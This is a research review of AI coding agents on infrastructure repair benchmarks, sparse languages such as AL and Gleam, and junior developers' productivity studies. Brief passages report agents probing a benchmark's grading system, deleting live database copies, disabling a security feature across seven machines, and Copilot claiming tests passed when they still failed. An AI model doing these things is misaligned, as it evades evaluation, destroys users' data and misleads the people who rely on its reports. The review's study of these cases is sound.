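InfraBench tests how well agents work on systems that are already running, for example when recovering a failed storage system. The best combination of model and tool, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, got a perfect score in 28 of 36 attempts. Across all 18 combinations, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, but only 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart. They passed 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up after themselves, though this figure comes from only two tasks and may not apply more widely. A developer who sees the system working again could easily miss that the repair won't last or that the cleanup is incomplete.

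Gao and colleagues also checked 16,511 commands for dangerous ones and flagged 27. Of these, 22 were attempts to find or inspect the benchmark's grading system. The other five were serious. In one case, an agent deleted live copies of a database's contents. In another, an agent turned off a security feature across seven machines to get around one faulty setting.

SREGym has 90 problems, each with one or more deliberate faults in a running system. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services working.) The systems run on Kubernetes, a widely used tool for managing programs across many machines, and simulated users keep sending them requests. An agent has to explain what caused the failure and then repair the system. A language model compares the explanation with the true cause, and automatic checks test whether the system has recovered.

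Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got both parts right in 60.7% of runs, and Codex with GPT-5.4 in 53.3%. When Clark and colleagues added "noise" (brief, harmless disturbances like those real systems always have), the figures fell to 53.7% and 45.9%. The agents tended to pursue the first odd thing they found, even when it was unrelated to the failure.

The agents did worst on 13 problems with kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks lacked. In one, a short overload makes requests time out, and automatic retries keep the system overloaded after the original cause has gone. No agent identified both the trigger and the setting that kept the failure going. When a disk returned errors, the agents blamed the application and never proposed checking the disk. Without noise, Claude Code's success rate was 28.2% on these 13 problems, compared with 60.8% on problems taken from older benchmarks. With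 so few problems the numbers are rough, and Claude Code did better on the 13 problems with noise than without.

Agents also repaired the system in 22 to 62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis, depending on the agent and the noise. That may be fine when service must be restored quickly, but the same failure could return if nobody finds the cause.

The benchmarks differ in how much of a deployment they actually test:

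| Source | What the test examines | Does anything run? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarasova and colleagues | A template of cloud resources | No |
| Jouini | Terraform files and their preview | No, the test never applies the plan |
| *Vibe Code Bench* | A new web application | Yes, in a sandbox |
| Ding and colleagues | A system rebuilt from the agent's files | Yes, in a sandbox |
| *DeployBench* | Software on a new cloud machine | Yes, on a rented machine |
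| Gao and colleagues | A repaired or newly installed system | Yes, on test machines |
| Clark and colleagues | A repaired service | Yes, with simulated users |

None of these tests puts real users or irreplaceable data at risk, so a mistake that would lose a clinic's bookings in real use only lowers the agent's score.

### Infrastructure changes in real projects

Developers already use agents for infrastructure in real projects. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure files. The number with traces of a coding agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total.

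Most of the agent-assisted pull requests came from developers who submitted the agent's work under their own names. Projects merged 87.4% of these, compared with 78.9% of pull requests with no trace of an agent. The rate is higher mainly because people use agents in projects that accept most changes anyway. Within the same project, the agent-assisted pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged.

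Agents' changes to permissions and stored data deserve close review. When agents added resources to existing infrastructure, 24.1% of the changes widened access permissions. About a quarter of their changes that moved or removed infrastructure could have destroyed stored data, though this estimate is tentative because Barrak and colleagues had very few confirmed cases to check their method against. They did not establish that agents are worse than people in either respect. In matched pairs from the same projects, agents and people introduced wasteful or fragile setups at almost the same rate (10.4% and 10.3%).

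A feature like the booking page often needs new code and new infrastructure together. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, tried to measure how much the infrastructure part delays an agent's pull request. Combined changes are usually larger, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they paired each combined pull request with one that changed only application code. The pull requests in each pair came from the same agent, used the same family of programming languages, touched a similar part of a project and changed about the same number of application files, and either both or neither included tests.

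In the main dataset, with 687 pairs, the median time to merge was 16.6 hours for combined changes and 3.47 hours for the others. Soualhi and Suleiman then fitted a model of the form

log(time to merge) = *a* + *bD* + other factors + error,

where *D* is 1 for a combined change and 0 otherwise. The other factors include the number of changed lines and the project's popularity. The infrastructure part multiplies the expected time by e^*b*, which came to 3.24, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.55 to 4.12.

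In the median pair, the combined change took only about 50 minutes longer. A second dataset, with just 80 pairs, showed no significant delay.

The study's claim to have found a causal effect also seems too strong. The two pull requests in a pair could come from different projects, and some projects are slower than others. The matching also couldn't account for the purpose of each change, and a feature that needs new infrastructure may be harder to check for reasons other than the infrastructure itself. The study includes only merged pull requests from June and July 2025.

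Much of the waiting seems to be for people to review the changes. In the main dataset, 43.1% of the combined changes were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, in a median time of about 26 minutes. When someone else commented or reviewed, the median was almost 50 hours. A long delay may therefore mean that a project is checking the change properly.

Only about 10% of the combined changes in that dataset touched files that describe cloud resources, while 77% touched continuous integration settings. Soualhi and Suleiman warn that an unreviewed change to these settings can alter the automatic checks meant to test it, so passing them proves very little.

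## Well-documented and sparse domains

An online booking page is a familiar job for a coding agent because many public projects contain something similar. Suppose the clinic now wants each booking to create an invoice in its accounting software, Microsoft's Business Central. Developers extend Business Central in a language called AL, which has very little public code. AL is a *sparse domain*, meaning a language, library or system with few examples in models' training data.

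People often explain why agents do well in Python by saying that Python is "well documented". That phrase covers at least four different advantages:

- Models saw many examples of working Python code in training.
- Python has a good manual, which an agent can read while it works.
- Running the code or its tests tells the agent when something is wrong. In many other languages a *compiler*, which translates the program into a form the computer can run, also reports code that breaks the language's rules.
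- Most of Python hasn't changed since the model's training data ended.

Programming languages and libraries often lack at least one of documentation, automated checks and up-to-date public examples. Gleam, a language whose first stable version came out in March 2024, has an official manual and a strict compiler, but GitHub had only about 2,900 public Gleam projects in July 2025, compared with 21.5 million for Python. A company's private library may have a manual and tests but no public examples. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, has a huge number of public examples, but many are for older versions.

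Knowing which advantage an agent lacks is useful because a developer can supply a manual or a compiler in an afternoon but can't easily change what the model saw in training.

### Languages with almost no public code

Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, gave four models the same exercises in nine languages. No benchmarks existed for Gleam or for MoonBit, another new language, so they translated three sets of exercises, correcting ChatGPT's drafts by hand. In each exercise the model gets a description and the first line of a function, and has to write the rest. These are the results on the hardest set, which has 227 exercises:

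| Language | Public GitHub projects, July 2025 | Pass@1, from the worst to the best of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 70–89% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 59–86% |
| R | 981,000 | 40–80% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 55–69% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 27–84% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 45–73% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 28–52% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0–1% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1% |

Models generally score lower in languages with less public code, but the decline is uneven. OpenAI's o3-mini did almost as well in Haskell as in Java, which has about 120 times as many projects, while Qwen 3 solved only 27% of the Haskell exercises. Better models seem to need fewer examples, but below some amount of public code, all four models failed almost completely. They may have seen even less Gleam and MoonBit code than the table suggests, because only 560 Gleam and 7 MoonBit projects existed before March 2024, the latest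 known training cutoff among the four.

The models did somewhat better on the easier sets, scoring up to 20% in Gleam. Some of those exercises are so simple that knowing another language is enough. One asks for the volume of a cube, and the line "return l * l * l" is correct in both MoonBit and Java.

Most failures in Gleam and MoonBit were syntax errors, meaning the code broke the language's basic rules. Syntax errors made up about two-thirds of failures for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini. In most other languages, they made up less than 10%.

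The four models in this test came out in 2024 and 2025 and are now well out of date. They also had to write each function in one attempt, with no chance to compile it and fix the errors. So the 0–1% figure shows how much older models depended on examples, but very little about what a current coding agent can do in Gleam.

### Teaching a model a new language

Giagnorio and colleagues then tried several ways to make up for the missing examples. The simplest added either five similar pieces of code or relevant passages from the documentation to the prompt. They also made a short manual covering everything the exercises required and checked it by hand. This made the test easier than real work, where nobody knows in advance which pages of the manual a task will need.

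Other remedies changed the model itself. *Fine-tuning* trained it on pairs of descriptions and functions. *Further pre-training* used whole files of code along with the documentation, which gave it much more to learn from. But this works best on a *base model*, one that its developer hasn't yet trained to follow instructions, and the result is awkward to use as an assistant. The last remedy fixes that with simple arithmetic on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

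new model = further-trained base + (instruction-following version − original base).

The part in brackets is roughly what the developer's instruction training added. Adding it to the further-trained model costs almost nothing, and it worked surprisingly well. For Qwen 2.5 Coder, pass@1 on the hard exercises changed as follows:

| Remedy | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Five code examples in the prompt | 1.3% | 5.8% |
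| Retrieved documentation | 0.9% | 7.1% |
| Hand-checked manual | 1.8% | 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Further pre-training | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Further pre-training with instruction-following added | 26.1% | 32.6% |

For these models, a manual was a poor substitute for training on a lot of code. A company with its own language could use the last method on an open model, but even 33% is far below the worst Python score.

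### What a compiler adds

Newer models get much more out of feedback. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a language with about 2,300 public projects and a very strict compiler. GPT-5 solved 22 without help and 34 with passages from the Idris reference manual. When it could instead compile its code, read the errors and any failed tests, and try again up to 20 times, it solved 54.

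The comparison somewhat favors the compiler, because GPT-5 got many more attempts with it than with the manual. But extra attempts alone don't explain the result. In another version of the experiment, GPT-5 got only the failed tests from the exercise website, and it solved 27 exercises whether it had one more attempt or five. On the harder exercises, most of the revisions fixed compiler errors, and once a program compiled, it usually needed few further changes. GPT-5 could apparently solve the problems and mainly needed help writing the solutions in Idris. In Python, it had solved 45 of 50 of the same exercises on its own.

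Two other studies found similar effects. *PROBE* (2026) found that compiler feedback helped substantially more than an example in the prompt, especially where the first attempts contained simple errors. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports that giving one Qwen 3 model access to a compiler raised the share of its code that compiled by 33 percentage points. But code that compiles can still be wrong. In a hand check of three of that study's problems, the models with a compiler gave 14 incorrect solutions, compared with 26 without one.

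The results in *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrast sharply with the 1% score for MoonBit. The researchers asked agents to build whole programs in MoonBit, such as a ZIP file reader, from official technical standards. Each program needed between 1,000 and 10,000 lines of code, which the researchers estimate would take an experienced developer weeks or months to write. The agents had a compiler and a tenth of the tests, and could submit repeatedly until their program passed the hidden tests. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the 22 programs and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15.

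We can't credit the compiler with all of this improvement. The models were newer and had probably seen more MoonBit, they could search the web, and they could learn from failed submissions. The benchmark is also in MoonBit's own code repository, and the language's designers have an interest in showing that AI can use it. Still, an agent could hardly complete 19 such programs unless it could write MoonBit quite well.

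Feedback didn't help every model equally. Six others, mostly cheaper or older ones, tried only the six easiest programs, and most of them completed at most two. One of them, Kimi K2.5, passed 92% of the individual tests but completed only two programs, because a single failed test meant failing the whole task.

### How agents cope with very strange languages

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) examines how agents adapt to a language they hardly know. It uses four *esoteric languages*, which were invented as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has only eight commands, each a single symbol, for moving along a row of memory cells and changing the numbers in them. Befunge-98 commands sit on a two-dimensional grid. Whitespace programs use only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like plays.

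The exercises were simple tasks, such as sorting a list of numbers. Models solve nearly all of them in Python, so the difficulty comes almost entirely from the language. Each agent worked through 80 exercises per language. It could run its code any number of times and had three chances to submit a program that passed six hidden tests.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
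|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 88% | 80% | 80% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70% | 80% | 15% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 21% | 14% | 6% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 8% | 5% | 5% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31% | 3% | 6% | 5% | 11.3% |

The same six models all score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests Python. A team that picks a cheaper model because it does almost as well in Python could find it much less capable in a language with few examples.

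In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two best agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, a technique called *metaprogramming*. On one exercise, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator, which produced 24,500 characters that passed. A person or model writing Brainfuck directly has to keep track of what every memory cell holds and where the program currently is. In Python, the agent can name each cell, write the code for addition once, and reuse it.

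Without being told to, the agents wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck exercises, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked about as well as those in Python, so the benefit came from using a familiar language, which didn't have to be Python.

Weaker agents could not copy the method from a description alone. Given written advice based on Opus 4.6's approach, Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 Brainfuck exercises. When it also got a small library of working helper code, containing no solutions, it solved 64, as many as Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 reached only 7, and it stayed near the bottom no matter how many times it could run its code. This suggests that a team with an unusual in-house language should give its agents working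 code to build on as well as written advice.

Metaprogramming may be less useful in ordinary work. Esoteric languages are tiny, their rules are complete and public, and anyone can run them, whereas a company's own language may have hundreds of undocumented functions and run only on the company's servers. Nobody could reasonably review 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, so a colleague would have to review the program that generated it and trust the output. Sharma and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen some programs in these languages, though public code contains far less of them than of mainstream languages.

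### Private libraries

Many companies work in a popular language but rely on libraries that nobody outside the company has seen. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documentation is enough for a model to use such libraries. Two recent public Python libraries stood in for private ones: ndonnx, which works with arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics chips. Experienced programmers wrote 356 tasks, most of which required combining several library functions.

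The models tried each task without documentation and then with the exact specification of every function it required, which is better than any search of a manual could provide. Even so, on the numba-cuda tasks, Llama 3.1 70B improved only from 35.9% to 44.2%, and DeepSeek-V3 only from 30.0% to 39.0%. Scores without documentation are above zero partly because some tasks can be solved without the library. The gains varied a lot, and one small Qwen model went from 23.4% to 52.6% on the ndonnx tasks.

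Models often misused functions even when they had the specification. In one task, the program had to multiply every number in an array. The specification required at least one input to the "multiply" function to be an ndonnx array, and another function could convert ordinary arrays. The model skipped the conversion and the program crashed. In another task, the model called a function with one input when the specification listed three.

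With specifications, three small models' calls to functions that don't exist fell from 26% to 2% of all ndonnx calls. But their solutions still used fewer than half of the functions they were supposed to combine. The specifications seem to have taught the models which functions were available but not how to combine them, which examples teach well.

An agent would probably have corrected both mistakes above, since each causes an immediate error message. The models in this test couldn't run their code and were mostly small and from 2024. The results therefore underestimate current agents, at least for mistakes that make a program crash.

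Finding the right documentation may remain a problem for longer. Three automatic search methods found only 4% to 23% of the functions each task required. Irrelevant pages can also worsen performance. When one of the searches added numba-cuda documentation to ordinary Python exercises, the small Qwen model's score fell from 85% to 59%, apparently because models given such pages are more likely to use the library where it isn't needed.

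Zhang and colleagues trained each model on tasks and solutions it had generated for the library, starting with simple ones and combining them into harder ones. They kept only the solutions that ran correctly and that a judging model approved. This training raised scores by about 14 to 32 percentage points, usually more than giving the model perfect specifications did.

### Versions that changed after training

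Models can also make mistakes in popular languages, because much of the code they learned from may be out of date. Some changes between versions, such as the removal of a function, make the program crash, and the agent reads the error and fixes it. Other changes cause no error, but the program gives a different result.

Adding 0.1 ten times with Python's `sum` function gives 0.9999999999999999 in version 3.9 and 1.0 in version 3.12. The new answer is more accurate, but a program that checks new totals against ones stored before an upgrade may report that a clinic's accounts don't match.

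Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. For each affected program, they listed the possible repairs as combinations of ready-made pieces of code and ran them all to see which were right. A pre-release check that used only typical inputs let through 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, which they chose by reading the new version's release notes, cut this to 6.5%, and the stricter check rejected only about 1% of correct repairs.

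Writing that extra input doesn't seem to require an expert. A cheap model, GPT-5.6-luna, read only the release note and the program's requirements and wrote up to three inputs per program. With these inputs, 7.0% of wrong repairs still passed. The correct answers came from running the old program on the old version, so a team that upgrades should keep a working copy of the old system for a while.

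These percentages describe all the possible wrong repairs, and models make some of them much more often than others. When Chen and colleagues added wrong repairs that matched the old behaviour on typical inputs, about 17% of them passed the stricter check. In a further test, models wrote whole programs, and the extra input caught most of the wrong ones from two weaker models. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, but they were harder to find. About 71% of its wrong programs passed the typical check, and 48% still passed with the extra input. Better models may therefore leave a junior developer fewer mistakes to find, but those mistakes may be harder to spot.

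Agents also have trouble upgrading a library through a long series of releases, even in Python. In *SWE-Chain* (2026), they had to upgrade nine well-known Python packages through 155 successive releases, each time building on their own earlier work. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour, and the average was 44.8%. All the agents also broke things that had worked before. *SWE-Chain* tests library maintenance, which is harder than adapting a program that uses a library.

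### Where the gap is closing

The best evidence on real work in a sparse language concerns AL, the language behind the clinic's accounting software. In February 2026 a GitHub search found 338 openly licensed AL projects, compared with about 2.4 million in Python. In *BC-Bench*, Sun and Hansen (2026), who both work at Microsoft, collected 101 real bugs from the company's own AL code. The agents tested on these bugs could read and edit the code but, in the standard setup, couldn't compile it or run tests.

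Even so, Opus 4.6 fixed an average of 68.5% of the AL bugs in Claude Code and 65.1% in GitHub Copilot. GPT-4.1, released ten months earlier, fixed 16.6%. Opus 4.6 scores about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are in Python, though the two sets of bugs may differ in difficulty. It was also inconsistent on the AL bugs, fixing only about half of them in all five of its attempts.

Opus 4.6's failures in AL were very different from the older models' failures in Gleam. Of 176 failed attempts in Copilot, only 10 produced code that didn't compile. In 84, the agent changed the wrong file or the wrong part of the right one, and in 78 it found the right place but made the wrong change. Sun and Hansen found that most of those 78 were incomplete fixes or mistakes about how the business logic should work, and only 8 came from misusing AL or its functions. An agent that adds invoices to the clinic's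 accounts will probably write valid AL, but the junior developer may need someone who knows Business Central to check whether the invoices are right.

Most of these bugs needed only a few changed lines, and the surrounding code gave the agent examples to follow. The success rate fell from 79% to about 50% for fixes longer than ten lines. Gains on one benchmark also don't always carry over to other tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex beat its predecessor on SWE-Bench Pro but was not significantly better at writing tests in AL.

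Among popular languages, the amount of public code no longer predicts results very well. In *LoLBench* (2026), which sets large development tasks in big projects, the best agent completed 32% of the Python tasks, 11 to 14% of those in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++, and none in TypeScript, even though TypeScript is widely used. Averaged over 28 agents, however, the share of tests for new behaviour that passed was higher in C/C++ (48.5%) and Rust (46.3%) than in Python (31.7%), and lowest in Java (6.0%). Each language's tasks come from different projects, which may explain much of the variation. Python still leads in some kinds of work. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), where agents had to write a test that reproduces a reported bug, Python was the only language to beat the overall average with every combination of model and method.

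The gap is closing fastest where only examples are missing. The strongest agents can now write valid code in languages that every model failed at in Giagnorio and colleagues' test, though cheaper models often still can't. A compiler or a way to run tests helps close the gap much faster, as error messages did for the Terraform files in the previous section. But someone has to connect these tools to the agent, which can take considerable work. AL's tests, for example, run only inside a live Business Central system.

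It is less clear how much models have improved at learning from a manual alone. GPT-5 solved 12 more Idris exercises when given a manual, which is a real improvement but much smaller than its gain from using the compiler. The private-library results come from models too old to settle the question.

There is little sign that the gap is closing for changes made after training. Newer models are trained on newer library versions, but libraries keep changing after training ends. Agents can deal with many changes that raise errors by reading the messages, but a change that alters behavior without raising an error gives them nothing to react to unless someone reads the release notes and tests for it.

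## What junior developers get done with an assistant

Junior developers might gain the most from an assistant because they have the most gaps in their knowledge for it to fill, but instructing it and checking its work take experience. Experiments from the code completion era found that developers with an assistant finished more work, and that less experienced staff probably gained the most. The evidence on agents is less clear. The main studies look at experienced developers or whole companies, and some of them suggest that experienced people use agents better.

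### Field experiments with code completion

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three experiments that companies ran in 2022 and 2023 while deciding whether to adopt GitHub Copilot, then still a code completion tool. Microsoft gave a random half of 1,746 developers access several months before the rest. Accenture did the same for 61% of 320 developers, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer invited 3,054 developers in random order over about six weeks. The main measure of output was how many pull requests each developer completed per week.

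Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. A plain comparison of the two groups therefore understates what Copilot did for the people who used it, and comparing users with non-users would be misleading because keen adopters may differ from their colleagues in other ways. Cui and colleagues instead used the random offer itself. In its simplest form, the calculation is

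effect on users = difference in output between the groups / difference in the share using Copilot.

In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the group with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than the group without it. Use of the assistant differed between the groups by only about 18 percentage points on average, so the estimated increase for those who used it is about 22%. Neither figure is statistically significant on its own. The main estimate is a 26% increase, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. It combines all three companies and gives more weight to the weeks when use differed most.

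Cui and colleagues had data on job level and length of service only for Microsoft's developers, so their evidence about juniors comes from one company:

| Developers at Microsoft | Increase in pull requests | Increase in commits | Increase in builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short time at the company | 39% | 27% | 35% |
| Long time at the company | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Junior level | 40% | 21% | 29% |
| Senior level | 7% | 16% | 13% |

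A build turns the code into a program that can run. The less experienced group gained more on every measure, but none of the differences is statistically significant. However, offering Copilot raised output significantly more among juniors than among seniors, partly because more juniors adopted it.

The groups are also broader than what most people mean by junior developers. "Short time" meant less than the median tenure, which was between two and four years, so that group included veterans who had recently changed employers. More than half of the developers counted as junior level. The results are probably a fair guide to the less senior half of a large company's staff, but a weaker guide to someone in a first job.

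Evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved about 10% more of the work they saw, but the share of builds that succeeded at Accenture fell by 17%. Some Accenture developers may have accepted suggestions and then built the program just to test them.

### Who gets more from Cursor's agent

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied what happened after the code editor Cursor released an agent in November 2024 and later made it the default. According to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, Sarkar compared growth in merged pull requests at 24 organizations that already used Cursor with growth at eight that didn't. This comparison accounts for trends that affect both groups, such as a busy season, but not for changes that happened only at Cursor's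 customers.

Accounts of the study give different results. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz on Cursor's own website, reports an increase of 39%, while *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports 26%. Even the lower figure would be a large gain. The share of changes that teams later reversed didn't rise significantly, and the average merged change stayed about the same size, so teams weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the comparison group had only eight organizations, and results for whole organizations can't show whether juniors or seniors produced the extra work.

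Sarkar also had usage data for 86,665 developers. Junior developers were more likely to accept code from Cursor's completion feature, much as less experienced staff at Microsoft had been with Copilot. But developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code about 6% more often, even after Sarkar accounted for role, industry and seniority. This difference is modest. If the average developer accepted half of the agent's edits, a developer with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%.

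Experienced developers were also slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of the results. Perhaps they give clearer instructions, so the agent's work is closer to what they want. Schulz suggests they may be more confident in their ability to judge the code.

A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better work. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, but they seem unlikely to be better at getting good code out of it. Some may accept code that an engineer would reject. Junior developers' lower acceptance rate could therefore mean that they get worse results or that they are more careful.

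### Core and peripheral contributors

Public projects show what people do with an agent's work after accepting it. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 agent-written pull requests on GitHub from before August 2025 in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* They calculated what share of a project's closed pull requests each of the 1,701 developers involved had written or reviewed, and called roughly the top fifth "core" developers and the rest "peripheral".

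Peripheral developers spread their requests almost evenly over bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests. Core developers used agents more for tests and documentation, which together made up 43% of their accepted changes. The groups also handled the results differently:

| | Peripheral developers | Core developers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pull requests accepted | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| Accepted changes merged into the project's main version | 77.8% | 85.8% |
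| Median number of review comments | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Accepted changes that the developer edited first | 23.5% | 28.3% |
| Merged after passing every automatic check | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Merged without any automatic check | 19.1% | 11.2% |

In one case, a peripheral developer asked Copilot to convert a set of tests. Copilot reported that it had fixed a failure and that everything now passed, but the project's checks still failed. After several more rounds, the developer accepted the change with two checks failing.

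The equal acceptance rates offer limited reassurance, because in 93% of the accepted changes, the person who gave the agent the task also merged the result. Acceptance therefore mostly shows that people were satisfied with work they had requested.

"Peripheral" does not mean "junior", because a senior engineer who fixes one bug in somebody else's project is peripheral there, and a beginner who runs a small project alone may be core. Cynthia and colleagues also left out anyone with no pull requests before 2025, which removed many real newcomers.

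Some of the differences may come from the projects. For example, a project with no continuous integration has no checks to skip, and the comparison doesn't account for this. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between projects make up about two-fifths of the variation in how long pull requests take to resolve.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

In the best-known trial of AI coding tools, run by METR in 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects, mostly their own. METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI, which usually meant Cursor. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2 to 39%). According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), the developers believed they had been 20% more productive. That gap is a good reason to distrust surveys in which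 developers, junior or senior, estimate how much time AI saves them.

Robbes and colleagues point to possible reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted only 44% of the code the tool generated and spent 9% of their time waiting for it. Inexperience with Cursor may also have contributed. The one participant with more than 50 hours of practice was 38% faster with AI, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, though one person is very weak evidence.

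METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks now took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant, and METR believes the true gains were probably larger.

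Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part in METR's study, and 30 to 50% of participants held back certain tasks because METR might have required them to do those tasks without AI. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

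Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 23%. But if the developer submits only the six tasks with the 5% saving, the measured saving will be 5%, however carefully METR assigns the tasks.

A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), fits this explanation. It estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. The tasks developers withheld from the experiment were probably even more like this second group.

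Time has also become harder to measure, because some participants worked on something else while an agent ran and couldn't say how long either task had taken. Cursor reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users start a new chat while another agent is still running.

### Why the trials don't settle the matter for juniors

Participants in METR's second trial had a median of ten years' experience and worked on their own projects. A developer who already knows which file to change may lose time explaining the change to an agent, while a junior who would have spent the morning looking for that file could save several hours. The 2025 slowdown therefore doesn't imply that juniors will be slower too.

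The later speed-up doesn't show that junior developers will be faster either. An experienced developer can often reject a bad solution at a glance, while a junior may spend an afternoon trying to make it work. The main obstacle in the study of Cursor users mentioned earlier (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, in *Why AI Agents Still Need You*) was the agent's lack of project-specific knowledge. Someone who has worked on the project for years can supply that knowledge, but a junior who has just joined may not have it either.

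A senior developer at the clinic's web firm, for example, might know that a cancelled appointment must stay in the database because the accountant needs it, and would mention this when asking the agent to add a "cancel" button. A junior developer might not know this, and the agent could write a button that deletes the booking. The task would look finished and would probably have taken very little time.

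Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which novice developers struggled with agents because the tools were hard to use. The 17 mostly experienced developers they interviewed were heavy users but still found it difficult to review agents' code, and they expect less experienced people to find it harder. Experiments in which students built a website, or programmers learned an unfamiliar library called Trio, come closer to a junior's situation, but they are better evidence about learning than about what juniors get done.

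How much developers gain may depend on how much they already code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and found that AI tools, including agents, raised activity more among those who had been less active. Some were presumably juniors, but others may have been senior staff who spend most of their day in meetings.

### How output can rise while work moves to reviewers

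Suppose the junior developer at the web firm used to submit five pull requests a week, and a senior colleague spent half an hour reviewing each. With an agent, the junior submits ten. They are longer and the junior can't explain every part, so each review takes 75 minutes. Merged changes have doubled, but the colleague now spends 12.5 hours a week on reviews instead of 2.5. Whether the firm has gained depends on what the colleague would otherwise have done with the extra ten hours.

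None of the usual measures would show this. A count of merged changes leaves out the time others spent getting them ready to merge. Poor work can raise a count of closed tasks, since a bug in the first version becomes a new task that the junior can close the following week. Time per task, as METR measured it, comes from the developer's own records and excludes the reviewer's hours. It can also mislead if people use the time they save to write extra tests or documentation, because the work then takes as long as before but is worth more. Some of METR's participants reported differences of this kind.

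Measuring further along the path from code to finished product helps. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They then estimated the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool, compared with before |
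|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions of a program) | 1.3 times |

A company that counted lines of code would conclude that its developers had become 17 times as productive, while one that counted releases would find a gain of 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to people, who still have to review the changes and prepare each release. In their model, AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes at each stage, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight, the output of a stage is

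*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the work arriving from the stage before, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *X* while *H* stays the same raises *Y* by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by no more than 26%. An agent that also took over part of the review would loosen this limit, and so would better code that needed less of it.

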